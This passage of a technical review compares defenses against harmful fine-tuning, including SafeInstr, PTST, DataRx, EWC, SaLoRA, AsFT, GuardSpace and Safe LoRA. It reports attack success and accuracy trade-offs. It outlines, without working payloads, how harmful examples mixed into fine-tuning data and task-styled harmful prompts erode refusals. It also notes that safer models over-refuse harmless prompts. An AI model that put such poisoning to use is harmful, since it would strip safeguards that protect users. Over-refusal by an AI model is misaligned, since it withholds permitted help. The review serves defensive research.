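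Lyu and colleagues then added 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues to the GSM8K data. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 33.5% without the extra examples. None of the 520 direct harmful requests in AdvBench, another test set, succeeded. Attack success on DirectHarm4 was 2.5%, and it was 0.25% when both training and testing used plain prompts. Judging by these tests alone, adding safety examples solved the problem without reducing task accuracy.

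Safety examples did not fully protect against harmful requests phrased like the task. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that begin like school mathematics problems and end by asking for a social media post encouraging dangerous behavior. Under the safety prompt, the original model complied with none of them, but the model trained with safety examples and the safety prompt complied with 12%. With plain prompts throughout, the rate was 14%, compared with 4% for the original model. PTST lowered the rate to 4% with the safety examples and 5% without them. Developers should therefore test with some harmful prompts written in the style of the fine-tuning data, because standard test sets may resemble the safety examples too closely.

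### The same defenses on newer models

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested these defenses on the same data, with 100 safety examples for each method that uses them. The table shows averages over harmful ratios from 5% to 25%, with Gemma-3-4B and 1,000 training examples. BEA appears in the paper as "BESA".

| Defense | SST-2: harmful score | SST-2: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: harmful score | GSM8K: accuracy (%) |
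|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | 49.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 60.0 |
| SafeInstr | 22.8 | 94.2 | 20.9 | 56.2 |
| BEA | 15.2 | 93.6 | 11.7 | 60.2 |
| Lisa | 32.8 | 94.1 | 8.2 | 61.8 |
| PTST | 11.7 | 93.4 | 6.8 | 57.4 |
| SafeGrad | 4.0 | 93.7 | 3.8 | 66.2 |

All the losses on SST-2 were below 1 point. On GSM8K, SafeInstr lost 3.8 points and PTST 2.6, while Lisa gained 1.8 and was much safer than SafeInstr. Lisa's loss on Llama-2 therefore didn't recur on this model.

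Safety examples quickly lose their effect as harmful data increase, which the averages do not show. With SafeInstr on SST-2, the harmful score was 3.1 at a harmful-data ratio of 5% and 37.5 at 25%, while accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the baseline throughout. There were 100 safety examples, compared with 50 harmful ones at the lower ratio and 250 at the higher. A provider that first filters the uploaded data may get good protection from SafeInstr with almost no loss of accuracy, but one that faces deliberate attacks should not rely on it.

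Protection also varied by model. On SST-2, BEA lowered the harmful score from 53.1 to 6.0 on Llama-3-8B, but only from 45.5 to 42.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. Lisa helped Qwen but barely helped Llama-3. PTST was more consistent. Its harmful scores were between 9.8 and 16.3 on all three models, and it reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

SafeGrad uses safety examples to edit the training steps. When the gradient for the user's task, $g_{\text{task}}$, opposes the gradient for safety, $g_{\text{safe}}$, it removes the opposing part:

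$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

The method then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight. The safety loss trains the model to match the original model's word probabilities on harmful prompts, which provides more information per example than a single written refusal. Twenty safety examples worked as well as 200. There is little reason to use a large weight, since raising it from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harmful score only from 4.4 to 3.4 and reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%.

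SafeGrad's 6.2-point gain on GSM8K is hard to interpret because Yi and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If undefended training made the model worse at mathematics, a defense could appear to improve learning just by keeping the model close to the original. In the Qwen-3.5-4B experiments described earlier, where half the data were harmful, SafeGrad lost accuracy on GSM8K and protected much less well. It also used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as undefended training, while Lisa used two and a half times as much.

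### Which safety examples to add

Recent work has focused on choosing better safety examples, because poorly chosen ones can make a model less safe. *DataRx* added 1% safety data to the fine-tuning data for seven harmless tasks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average attack success was 20.2% without safety data, 7.5% with random examples from the Aegis dataset, and 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails. *DataRx* attributes the increase to noisy examples in BeaverTails. Choosing the examples with the longest answers also raised attack success, to more than 50% with either dataset.

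DataRx instead picks examples that would teach the model something. It compares the model's internal state for the reference refusal with its state for the answer it would give now, and chooses examples where the refusal signal is much stronger for the reference. DataRx lowered attack success to 13.7% with BeaverTails and 4.3% with Aegis. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) selects refusals of harmful requests spread across categories of harm. With 150 examples, the model's harmfulness score was 1.19, compared with 1.48 for random examples and 2.37 for none, and the model stayed helpful.

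*DataRx* reports that accuracy generally changed by no more than about 2 points. Llama-3 with random Aegis examples lost an average of 0.2 points over the seven tasks. The exception was Mistral-7B, which lost 4.1 points on GSM8K with random BeaverTails examples and 3.2 with selected ones. The accuracy figures for the DataRx method are less reliable. For both Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, they are identical to two decimals on six of the seven tasks whether the safety data came from BeaverTails or Aegis. Different training data is very unlikely to produce such matches, so some of the numbers are probably copying errors.

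Another option is to let the model write its own safety data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, prompt it for safety-related requests, record its answers, and replace the unsafe answers with refusals. They then use these examples for 10% of the training data. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this lowered the average harmful score from 6.3 to 0.6 over five harmless tasks, with an average accuracy loss of 0.2 points. Mistral-7B lost much more:

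| Safety data for Mistral-7B | Average harmful score | WinoGrande accuracy (%) | MedQA accuracy (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 82.4 | 56.9 | 55.8 |
| Aegis | 12.8 | 80.8 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Self-generated | 13.7 | 73.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |

Aegis and the self-generated data made Mistral about equally safe, but Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande fell 9.3 points with the self-generated data and only 1.6 with Aegis. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. The figures are averages of three runs, so one run that ended near the 50% expected from guessing could account for most of the 9.3-point drop. Fang and colleagues describe the losses as minimal, which is true of most of their results but not of this one. On this evidence, a developer using Mistral would do better with Aegis.

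Models can still over-refuse when the safety examples are better selected. When *DataRx* varied the amount of safety data added to GSM8K, safer models generally refused more of the harmless XSTest prompts. Larger amounts of Aegis data also sometimes raised attack success again. A developer can start with carefully checked refusals as about 1% of the fine-tuning data and add more only if tests on both harmful and harmless prompts justify it.

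Some methods weight examples as well as selecting them. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) selects safety-oriented examples, then gives them a weight of $\rho$ and the ordinary medical data a weight of $1-\rho$. It leaves the medical data unscreened so that training still covers the whole field. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) learns a weight for every example the user uploads. When 20% to 90% of the examples were harmful, it gave low weights to almost all the harmful examples and high weights to most of the harmless ones. Harmless examples that receive low weights contribute less to learning the task, so a customer whose legitimate data resemble harmful text, such as a security company, could lose more accuracy than average.

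## Restricting how far fine-tuning can move the model

A provider can limit how much fine-tuning changes the model, instead of selecting or weighting examples. If the weights stay close enough to the safety-trained ones, the model should still refuse harmful requests whatever the user's data contain. But the weights also have to change for the model to learn the user's task, so how much task accuracy drops depends on which changes the defense prevents.

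### General penalties on change

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) dates from 2017, when researchers developed it to stop neural networks from forgetting old tasks as they learned new ones. If $\theta^*$ stands for the safety-trained weights, EWC minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old model's predictions depend on weight $i$. Moving an important weight therefore incurs a larger penalty than moving an unimportant one by the same amount.

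KL regularization penalizes changes in the model's outputs instead. It adds a term to the training loss, the KL divergence, which measures how much the fine-tuned model's word probabilities differ from the safety-trained model's. The weights can change by any amount as long as the outputs stay similar.

Huang and colleagues compared Vaccine with both methods. The table shows EWC's results for Llama-2-7B, apparently with 5% harmful examples in the fine-tuning data. The figures for the share of accuracy gain lost are rough, because the only starting accuracies available are for a model trained with Vaccine.

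| Task | Harmful score: undefended | Harmful score: EWC | Accuracy: undefended (%) | Accuracy: EWC (%) | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 94.8 | 87.4 | 10% |
| AGNews | 52.6 | 49.8 | 89.2 | 66.8 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 51.4 | 23.4 | 5.8 | 83% |
| AlpacaEval | 67.8 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 27.9 | – |

EWC prevented most of the model's learning on GSM8K. On AGNews, accuracy fell by 22.4 points while the harmful score fell by only 2.8. The smaller OPT-2.7B's accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 92.0% to 47.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

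Part of EWC's loss on GSM8K may come from using a single adapter for both safety training and the user's task, whereas the undefended baseline used two. In another comparison, an undefended model with a single adapter scored 18.6% on GSM8K. Measured against that score, EWC's loss would be 12.8 points instead of 17.6.

On SST-2, EWC's harmful score was 50.6 at all five harmful ratios from 0% to 20% and at all five dataset sizes. The penalty seems to have kept the model's behavior on harmful prompts almost unchanged, so it still answered about half of them unsafely. With clean data, the undefended model was slightly safer, at 48.6, and 5.6 points more accurate. EWC was safer than no defense only at higher harmful ratios, but its accuracy loss also rose, to 13.6 points at a ratio of 20%.

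KL regularization did worse, with accuracy 9.1 points below the baseline and a harmful score 1.5 points above it, averaged over the same five ratios. Huang and colleagues tested each method at only one strength in these comparisons, so a weaker penalty might have preserved more accuracy. When they combined EWC with Vaccine, accuracy depended heavily on the penalty's strength.

### How selective restrictions work

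A restriction should reduce accuracy less if it blocks only the changes that damage refusals. Suppose an update has two parts, a change of size 1 that weakens refusals and a change of size 4 that teaches the task. A penalty that shrinks the whole update until the harmful part is 0.1 also shrinks the useful part to 0.4. A selective restriction could leave the useful part at 4. In practice, the harmful part is hard to identify, especially when both parts use the same directions in the model's weights.

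SaLoRA protects the directions in which a layer represents harmful prompts. Li, Si and colleagues (2025) designed it after training linear classifiers on Llama-2-7B-Chat's internal states to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10 points after LoRA fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found no such decline, but they read the state at the last word of the request, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over the text. The information may remain at the end of the prompt even if the average state changes.

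To build the safety module, Li and colleagues run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and collect each layer's outputs. They find the 32 directions that account for most of those outputs and make them the columns of a matrix $U$. The adapter $AB$ then becomes

$$(I - UU^\top)AB$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying by $I - UU^\top$ removes anything the adapter would add along the protected directions. If a layer had two outputs and $U$ protected the first, an adapter output of $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, 4,064 directions remain available for the task.

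Even this small restriction apparently interferes with learning. SaLoRA starts the adapter from weights that are important for the user's task. Without that initialization, it was less accurate than plain LoRA. Li and colleagues suggest that the safety module alters the gradients and makes training converge less well.

*AsFT* uses the difference between a chat model's weights and those of its base version, from before safety training. This difference, $d$, is the alignment direction. The method splits the weight update $\Delta W$ into a part along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it, and penalizes only the perpendicular part:

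$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\|^2, \qquad C = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top$$

AsFT penalizes movement perpendicular to the alignment direction $d$ because harmful updates were almost perpendicular to it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. Random directions were almost perpendicular too, at 0.0085, as expected in a space with billions of dimensions. Useful updates may well be the same. If so, the penalty restricts them as well as harmful ones, much like a penalty on the size of the whole update. Penalizing movement along $d$ instead did not make the model safer, but this would also happen if almost none of the update lay in that direction.

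SafeGrad, described in the previous section, changes the task gradient only at training steps where it conflicts with the safety gradient. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between the two gradients of 0.02 on clean data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. At a similarity of −0.16, removing the conflicting part still leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.16^2}$, or about 99%, of the task gradient's length. Much of the protection therefore probably comes from the safety gradient that the method adds, although individual steps may conflict more than the average.

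GuardSpace, from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, restricts which inputs the adapter can respond to. It works as follows:

1. Run 520 harmful prompts through the original model and collect each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$.
2. Compute $XX^\top$ and find its null space, the directions in which those inputs have no component.
3. Build a matrix $P$ that keeps only the part of an input lying in the null space.
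4. Train the adapter as $ABP$ instead of $AB$.

For any of the 520 prompts, $PX = 0$, so the adapter adds nothing to the layer's output, however much $A$ and $B$ change. This guarantee does not extend to new harmful prompts, which may have components outside the directions covered by the sample. Task inputs usually contain other directions that the adapter can use, but it cannot use any directions they share with the harmful prompts. A large sample may leave no exact null space, in which case an implementation has to treat very small components as zero.

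GuardSpace also starts its adapter from the parts of the original weights that contribute least to the layer's outputs on harmful prompts. This is meant to improve learning as well as safety.

### Accuracy on clean data

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning without harmful examples. The SaLoRA row is for rank-32 adapters and gives average accuracy over eight commonsense reasoning tests.

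| Defense | Task | Harmful score: undefended | Harmful score: defended | Accuracy: undefended (%) | Accuracy: defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | Commonsense reasoning | 5.8 | 1.4 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| AsFT | AGNews | 2.4 | 1.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| AsFT | GSM8K | 8.8 | 2.4 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GuardSpace | GSM8K | 8.8 | 2.8 | 24.6 | 26.0 |

None of these defenses lowers accuracy much. AsFT lowered GSM8K accuracy by 1.4 points, about 13% of the gain from fine-tuning over the starting model's 13.8%, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

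Fine-tuning did not always make models more harmful. The undefended model's harmful score on AGNews was no higher than before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe after five passes over harmless tasks as before. A provider that is confident the data are clean and narrow may not need to restrict fine-tuning.

SaLoRA's apparent gain comes mostly from one test. On HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 47.6%. Averaged over the other seven tests, SaLoRA was 0.3 points less accurate than LoRA. With rank-16 and rank-64 adapters, its average on those seven tests was higher than LoRA's, by 1.9 and 0.7 points respectively.

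Plain LoRA is also a weak baseline for SaLoRA because it lacks SaLoRA's special initialization. PiSSA, an undefended LoRA variant that also starts from parts of the original weights, is a fairer one. At the three ranks, SaLoRA's average accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below PiSSA's to 1.7 points above it. SaLoRA's harmful rate was at most 1.4%, compared with 5.8% to 10.1% for PiSSA. This suggests that SaLoRA can protect a model with little or no loss of accuracy on clean data.

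Li and colleagues ran a harder safety test by fine-tuning four models on Alpaca. For Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-32 adapters, the harmful rate was 31.7% with LoRA and 4.4% with SaLoRA. For Mistral-7B-Instruct with rank-16 adapters, it was 82.5% with LoRA and 31.7% with SaLoRA, compared with 47.8% for the original model. They did not measure accuracy on Alpaca. They built the safety module from 70% of the AdvBench prompts and tested it on the other 30%, so the test prompts closely resembled those used to build the defense.

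### Accuracy on contaminated data

The results for AsFT and GuardSpace are also good when a tenth of the data are harmful. These figures are for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on 1,000 examples:

| Model | SST-2: harmful score | SST-2: accuracy (%) | AGNews: harmful score | AGNews: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: harmful score | GSM8K: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.4 | 28.9 | 2.4 | 64.7 | 2.4 | 13.8 |
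| Undefended baseline | 48.0 | 94.5 | 17.6 | 84.3 | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| AsFT | 6.0 | 93.3 | 4.0 | 84.3 | 14.4 | 26.0 |
| GuardSpace | 1.2 | 95.6 | 2.4 | 85.6 | 3.6 | 28.0 |

AsFT lost 1.2 points on SST-2, about 2% of the gain, and nothing on the other two tasks. GuardSpace was more accurate than the undefended model on all three. The AsFT and GuardSpace papers report identical figures for AsFT and the undefended model, so these count as one set of measurements.

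Zhang and colleagues also tested harmful ratios of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on GSM8K. On average across these ratios, the undefended model had a harmful score of 47.7 and accuracy of 24.5%. With AsFT, the figures were 14.6 and 24.6%, and with GuardSpace they were 2.5 and 25.9%. As the ratio increased, AsFT's harmful score rose from 7.2 to 20.8, while GuardSpace's stayed between 1.2 and 3.6.

GuardSpace's higher accuracy probably doesn't come from the protection. Its adapters had rank 128, compared with rank 8 for the baseline, so they could learn more. Zhang and colleagues ran a more informative comparison at a 10% harmful ratio by removing only the matrix $P$. The model then scored 28.6% on GSM8K with a harmful score of 52.0, while the full method scored 28.0% with a harmful score of 3.6. By this measure, the restriction lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, or about 4% of the gain from fine-tuning.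 This is the best evidence in these experiments that a selective restriction can protect a model with little loss of accuracy, although it comes from one model and one task.

Results on other models are more mixed. On AGNews at a 10% harmful ratio, AsFT raised accuracy by 2.0 points on Llama-3-8B but lowered it by 2.4 on Qwen-2-7B and 1.7 on Gemma-2-9B. Harmful scores ranged from 32.0 to 73.6 without AsFT and from 5.2 to 15.2 with it. On GSM8K, undefended fine-tuning raised Qwen-2-7B's accuracy from 49.0% to 66.4%. AsFT reached 63.4%, losing 17% of that gain, and GuardSpace reached 65.4%, losing 6%.

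On SST-2 with Gemma-3-4B, SafeGrad lost at most 0.9 points of accuracy at each harmful ratio from 5% to 25%, and its harmful score stayed between 3.3 and 4.4. On AGNews, averaged over the same ratios, it reduced the harmful score from 42.0 to 3.9, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.9%. Yi and colleagues report accuracy only for contaminated data, so the loss for a customer with clean data is unknown. It may be similar, because SafeGrad adds the safety gradient at every step, even when it doesn't conflict with the task gradient.

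The only report on SaLoRA with contaminated data comes from Zhang and colleagues, who left it out of their comparison because its results were consistently worse than those of all the other defenses. They do not give the figures, and an error in their reproduction could be responsible. Still, SaLoRA's good results on clean data may not carry over to contaminated data.

### What theory predicts

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* analyzes two kinds of restriction mathematically. It measures capability by the gap $G_f$ between the model's loss on the user's data and the lowest possible loss. A larger gap means the model has learned less of the task.

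One kind of restriction limits the loss on safety examples, in practice by adding that loss to the training objective with weight $\lambda$. The analysis assumes that the model can represent the desired answers to both kinds of prompt and that training finds the best solution. The capability gap then satisfies

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} q(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{safety answers to } x \,\|\, \text{task answers to } x\big)$$

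where $q(x)$ is the frequency of prompt $x$ in the safety data. The bound is large when the same prompts appear in both datasets with different answers. If no prompt appears in both, the bound is zero for any $\lambda$, and the model can learn the task perfectly while staying safe.

The other kind keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safety-trained weights $\theta_s$. Here the analysis assumes that neither the safety loss nor the slope of the task loss changes too abruptly nearby. The safety loss can then rise by at most $\epsilon$ times a constant that measures its sensitivity. If $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at $\theta_s$ and $L$ limits how fast that gradient changes, then

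$$G_f \le G_f(\theta_s) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L}$$

The subtracted term is the improvement that training is guaranteed to make. The proof assumes that a step of length $\|g\|/L$ is allowed. If steps are limited to a shorter length $\epsilon$, the guaranteed improvement is only $\epsilon\|g\| - L\epsilon^2/2$, which approaches zero as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For example, with $\|g\| = 2$ and $L = 4$, the full step has length 0.5 and lowers the loss by at least 0.5. A limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$ reduces the guarantee to 0.18.

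These formulas are upper bounds on how much the model fails to learn, so they do not prove that a safe model must lose accuracy. They do suggest that a loss is likely when the safety data contradict the task data on the same prompts, or when the weights cannot change enough.

The reported results broadly agree with the prediction about overlapping prompts. SafeGrad compares the fine-tuned and original models on harmful prompts. It lost less than a point of accuracy on SST-2, which consists of film reviews and contains no such prompts. The KL regularization that Huang and colleagues tested lost about 9 points. They describe it as a term in the fine-tuning loss, which suggests that they applied it to the user's own prompts. If so, the overlap was complete, and the model had to learn new answers to the same prompts on which it was imitating its old ones.

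However, defenses that add safety examples sometimes lose accuracy even when those examples don't obviously overlap with the user's data, as SafeInstr did on GSM8K. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a small adapter trained for a few passes may not find the best solution. But it means a provider can't rely on separate datasets to eliminate the accuracy loss. Harmful examples in the user's data do overlap with the safety data, but the defense is meant to keep the model from learning them. Failing to learn them is included in the formula's lost capability but not in fine-tune accuracy.

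EWC's large drops in accuracy fit the prediction about restricting how far the model can move. In the paper's own experiments with Llama-2-7B, limiting how far the weights could move also reduced capability more than limiting the safety loss did. These experiments are a weak test of safety because they measured training loss instead of accuracy and used Orca, a collection of general instructions, in place of refusals.

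The theorem covers a limit that is the same in every direction, but its proof also works for a restriction that blocks only some directions. If $P$ now stands for the projection onto the allowed directions in weight space, the guaranteed improvement becomes $\|Pg\|^2/2L$. A defense can therefore block many directions and keep most of this improvement if little of the task gradient lies along them. This would explain why removing GuardSpace's restriction made so little difference to accuracy.

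AsFT lost almost no accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but in *Beyond Average Safety* it eliminated the entire GSM8K gain from fine-tuning Qwen-3.5-4B. Undefended fine-tuning added about 10 points to the Llama model's accuracy and 46 to the Qwen model's. The larger gain may have required a larger update, which AsFT's penalty would have suppressed more strongly. Half of the Qwen model's fine-tuning data was harmful, which may also have contributed.

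### Detecting a restriction that blocks learning

A strong enough restriction always keeps the model about as safe as it was before fine-tuning, because it prevents the model from changing. The provider could get the same result by returning the original model to the customer.

The simplest way to check that the model has learned the task is to compare its training loss on the user's harmless examples with that of an undefended model trained for the same number of steps. Loss on harmful examples should be averaged separately, because a successful defense keeps it high. If the loss on harmless examples barely falls, the restriction is keeping the model from learning the task. If it is still falling when training ends, the model may only need more steps, although the provider should measure safety again after adding them. If it falls as far as the undefended model's but test accuracy is lower,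 the problem is more likely overfitting or the format of the answers.

The share of the fine-tuning gain that a defense loses shows how much the blocked learning matters. EWC lost 83% of the gain on GSM8K, and AsFT lost 107% on Qwen-3.5-4B. Both are clear failures, even though both models were safer than their undefended baselines. An easy task may hide such a failure, so a provider should test on at least one task where undefended fine-tuning makes a large difference.

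The share can't be used for Gemma-2-9B on GSM8K, because undefended fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy from 77.2% to 69.8%. AsFT scored 74.2%, 4.4 points higher than undefended fine-tuning, possibly only because it changed the model less. The original model was more accurate and safer than every fine-tuned version, so the provider should fix the training data or settings before comparing defenses.

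If a restriction blocks learning, the provider can try weaker settings. For AsFT on Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy was stable for $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10 and fell at higher values. If the Qwen-3.5-4B experiment used the paper's default $\lambda$ of 1, it lost accuracy within that same range, so the provider has to repeat the search for each new model and task.

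## Projecting a finished adapter with Safe LoRA

A provider can also let fine-tuning run without restrictions and then edit the finished adapter. Safe LoRA, a popular defense of this kind developed by Hsu and colleagues, changes the adapter's updates in only some layers and needs no further training or safety data. The provider can test the same adapter before and after the edit, so differences between training runs need not affect the measured loss of accuracy. The provider can also try other defense strengths without retraining.

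### How Safe LoRA edits an adapter

Safe LoRA needs the chat model and its base version, both of which Meta publishes for its Llama models. For each weight matrix that has an adapter, the method computes the same difference that AsFT uses,

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

which Hsu and colleagues call the alignment matrix. They hypothesize that fine-tuning makes a model unsafe when its updates point away from $V$. They call each adapted matrix a layer, and treat each layer separately:

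1. Use $V$ to build a matrix $C$ that projects updates onto the directions of $V$.
2. Multiply the adapter's update, $\Delta W = AB$, by $C$ to get the projected update.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the original and projected updates.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, replace the update with its projection. Otherwise, keep the original.

The cosine similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle}{\|\Delta W\|\,\|C\Delta W\|}$$

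where the top line multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. Suppose an update has only two entries, $(3, 4)$, and the alignment direction is the first axis. The projection is $(3, 0)$ and the similarity is $9/(5 \times 3) = 0.6$. With $\tau = 0.5$ the update stays as it is, and with $\tau = 0.7$ it becomes $(3, 0)$. The threshold is therefore the defense strength, because a higher one replaces more layers.

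The exact projection has the same form as AsFT's:

$$\hat{C} = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

Computing it took 2.17 seconds on a data-center GPU. Hsu and colleagues normally use a faster approximation, which took less than a hundredth of a second:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

Here $\|V\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of $V$'s squared entries. In the Safe LoRA paper's tests, the approximation did at least as well as the exact version on both safety and general conversation.

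However, the two formulas can have very different effects. If $V$ is square and invertible, the exact formula simplifies to the identity matrix, so projecting changes nothing. The adapted matrices in Llama-2-7B are square, but the exact version did restore safety in that model, so presumably $V$ was not invertible or rounding errors affected the result.

The approximation also changes the length of an update. If $\sigma_j$ is the size of $V$ along its $j$-th principal direction, $C$ multiplies the part of the update in that direction by $\sigma_j^2/\|V\|_F$. Over all $d$ directions, these factors average $\|V\|_F/d$, which for a square matrix equals the root-mean-square size of $V$'s entries. If the entries had a root-mean-square size of 0.001, the average factor would also be 0.001. Parts of the update along $V$'s strongest directions would shrink less, but projecting a layer could still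 nearly delete its update. The cosine test cannot detect this shrinkage because it ignores length.

### What the alignment matrix contains

Safe LoRA can separate harmful learning from useful learning only if $V$ represents safety. But chat training also teaches a base model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and format its answers, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that $V$ includes instruction tuning as well as safety training. An update could therefore match $V$ because it improves instruction-following, or differ from $V$ because it teaches a harmless new skill.

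Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers, then projected the two updates onto the strongest directions of $V$. The same share of each update survived, so harmful training pointed away from $V$ no more than useful training did. Projecting onto these directions preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmfulness than projecting onto random directions did.

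Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture that was 20% harmful. For Qwen-2.5-3B, fine-tuning raised GSM8K accuracy from 61% to 73% and average harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update along the strongest half of $V$'s directions gave 65% accuracy and harmfulness of 1.69, which preserved a third of the accuracy gain and about two-fifths of the added harm. Removing the strongest directions instead also lowered both accuracy and harmfulness.

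They repeated the tests with a version of $V$ obtained by training only on safe answers to potentially harmful prompts, and the results were similar. The problem is therefore not just that $V$ includes instruction tuning. These experiments projected whole updates, whereas Safe LoRA leaves many layers unchanged, so it could still work well with a well-chosen threshold. But the results make it doubtful that the projection itself can separate harmful changes from useful ones.

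### Summaries with 100 harmful examples

Hsu and colleagues obtained their best-known results in the dialogue-summarization experiment that also tested SafeInstr and BEA. The table gives Safe LoRA's results and also shows results for models trained without the 100 harmful examples.

| Model and data | Llama-2-7B: Rouge-1 (%) | Llama-2-7B: attack success (%) | Llama-3-8B: Rouge-1 (%) | Llama-3-8B: attack success (%) |
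|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.0 | 3.0 | 28.7 | 6.4 |
| Contaminated data, undefended | 50.7 | 45.5 | 49.4 | 20.6 |
| Contaminated data, Safe LoRA | 49.8 | 8.8 | 49.0 | 10.3 |
| Clean data, undefended | 49.6 | 9.7 | 49.0 | 7.3 |
| Clean data, Safe LoRA | 51.0 | 3.9 | 47.6 | 7.0 |

On contaminated data, Safe LoRA lost 0.9 points on Llama-2 and 0.3 on Llama-3, about 5% and 2% of the gain from fine-tuning. It prevented most of the rise in attack success on both models, and SafeInstr did about as well.

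On clean data, Rouge-1 rose by 1.4 points on Llama-2 and fell by 1.4 on Llama-3. Both changes may be noise, because the test had only 200 conversations and there is no obvious reason for Safe LoRA to improve summaries. If the Llama-3 loss is real, it is about 7% of the gain, and attack success fell by only 0.3 points in return.

A further experiment suggests that the noise is larger than these losses in task performance. In what appears to be a repeat of the Llama-2 test with the same proportion of harmful data, the undefended model scored 46.2% instead of 50.7%, and attack success was 18.2% instead of 45.5%. Safe LoRA scored 49.7% this time, 3.5 points higher than the undefended model. With 30% harmful data, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 66.7% to 8.8%, and Rouge-1 fell by 1.3 points. With 50%, it lowered attack success from 80.9% to 10.3%, and Rouge-1 rose by 1.5 points.

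A test on Gemma gave a less favorable result. Undefended fine-tuning on the contaminated data raised Rouge-1 from 32.4% to 49.9%, and attack success to 93.3%. With Safe LoRA, Rouge-1 was 46.5%, a loss of about 20% of the gain, and attack success was still 32.4%. SafeInstr and BEA left the model even less safe.

### Training on nothing but harmful data

Hsu and colleagues also trained models on 100 harmful examples with no useful task. In this experiment, they projected every layer of the adapter and measured usefulness with MT-Bench scores.

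| Model | Llama-2-7B: MT-Bench | Llama-2-7B: attack success (%) | Llama-3-8B: MT-Bench | Llama-3-8B: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.31 | 3.0 | 5.18 | 7.3 |
| Undefended | 4.54 | 95.8 | 5.85 | 94.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 3.0 | 5.05 | 6.4 |

Safe LoRA brought both models back almost exactly to where they started. The training data contained nothing useful to learn, so the provider could have achieved the same result by discarding the adapter. Safe LoRA raised Llama-2's MT-Bench score from 4.54 to 6.34, which recovered what the harmful training had lost. For Llama-3, the harmful training had happened to raise the score, and Safe LoRA removed that increase as well.

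This result is expected if projecting a layer nearly deletes its update. The experiment shows that Safe LoRA can recover the original model, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep a new skill when every layer is projected. Advertised results of this kind are not evidence that a defense loses little accuracy.

A related test computed $V$ using a model that harmful fine-tuning had made unsafe in place of the official base model. Safety scores were almost the same, and the researchers concluded that the official versions are good enough. However, the adapter in this test was trained only on harmful data. If the projection nearly deletes such an adapter, almost any small $V$ would give similar scores.

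### Choosing the threshold

For the Llama-2 summaries, Hsu and colleagues set $\tau = 0.35$, which replaced 7 layers, about 11% of the total. When they varied the threshold, projecting more layers generally made the model safer and its summaries worse. Projecting about 11% gave the best balance, with a loss of less than 2 points of Rouge-1. Replacing a small number of layers could make a large difference because only a few had noticeably low similarity.

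For Llama-3, about 35% of the layers needed projection. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker safety training, which would make $V$ less effective. At a harmful ratio of 50%, they projected 34 layers of the Llama-2 adapter, more than half, without losing summary quality. Perhaps learning to summarize dialogues requires changes to only a few layers. If so, results on this task would understate the accuracy lost on harder tasks.

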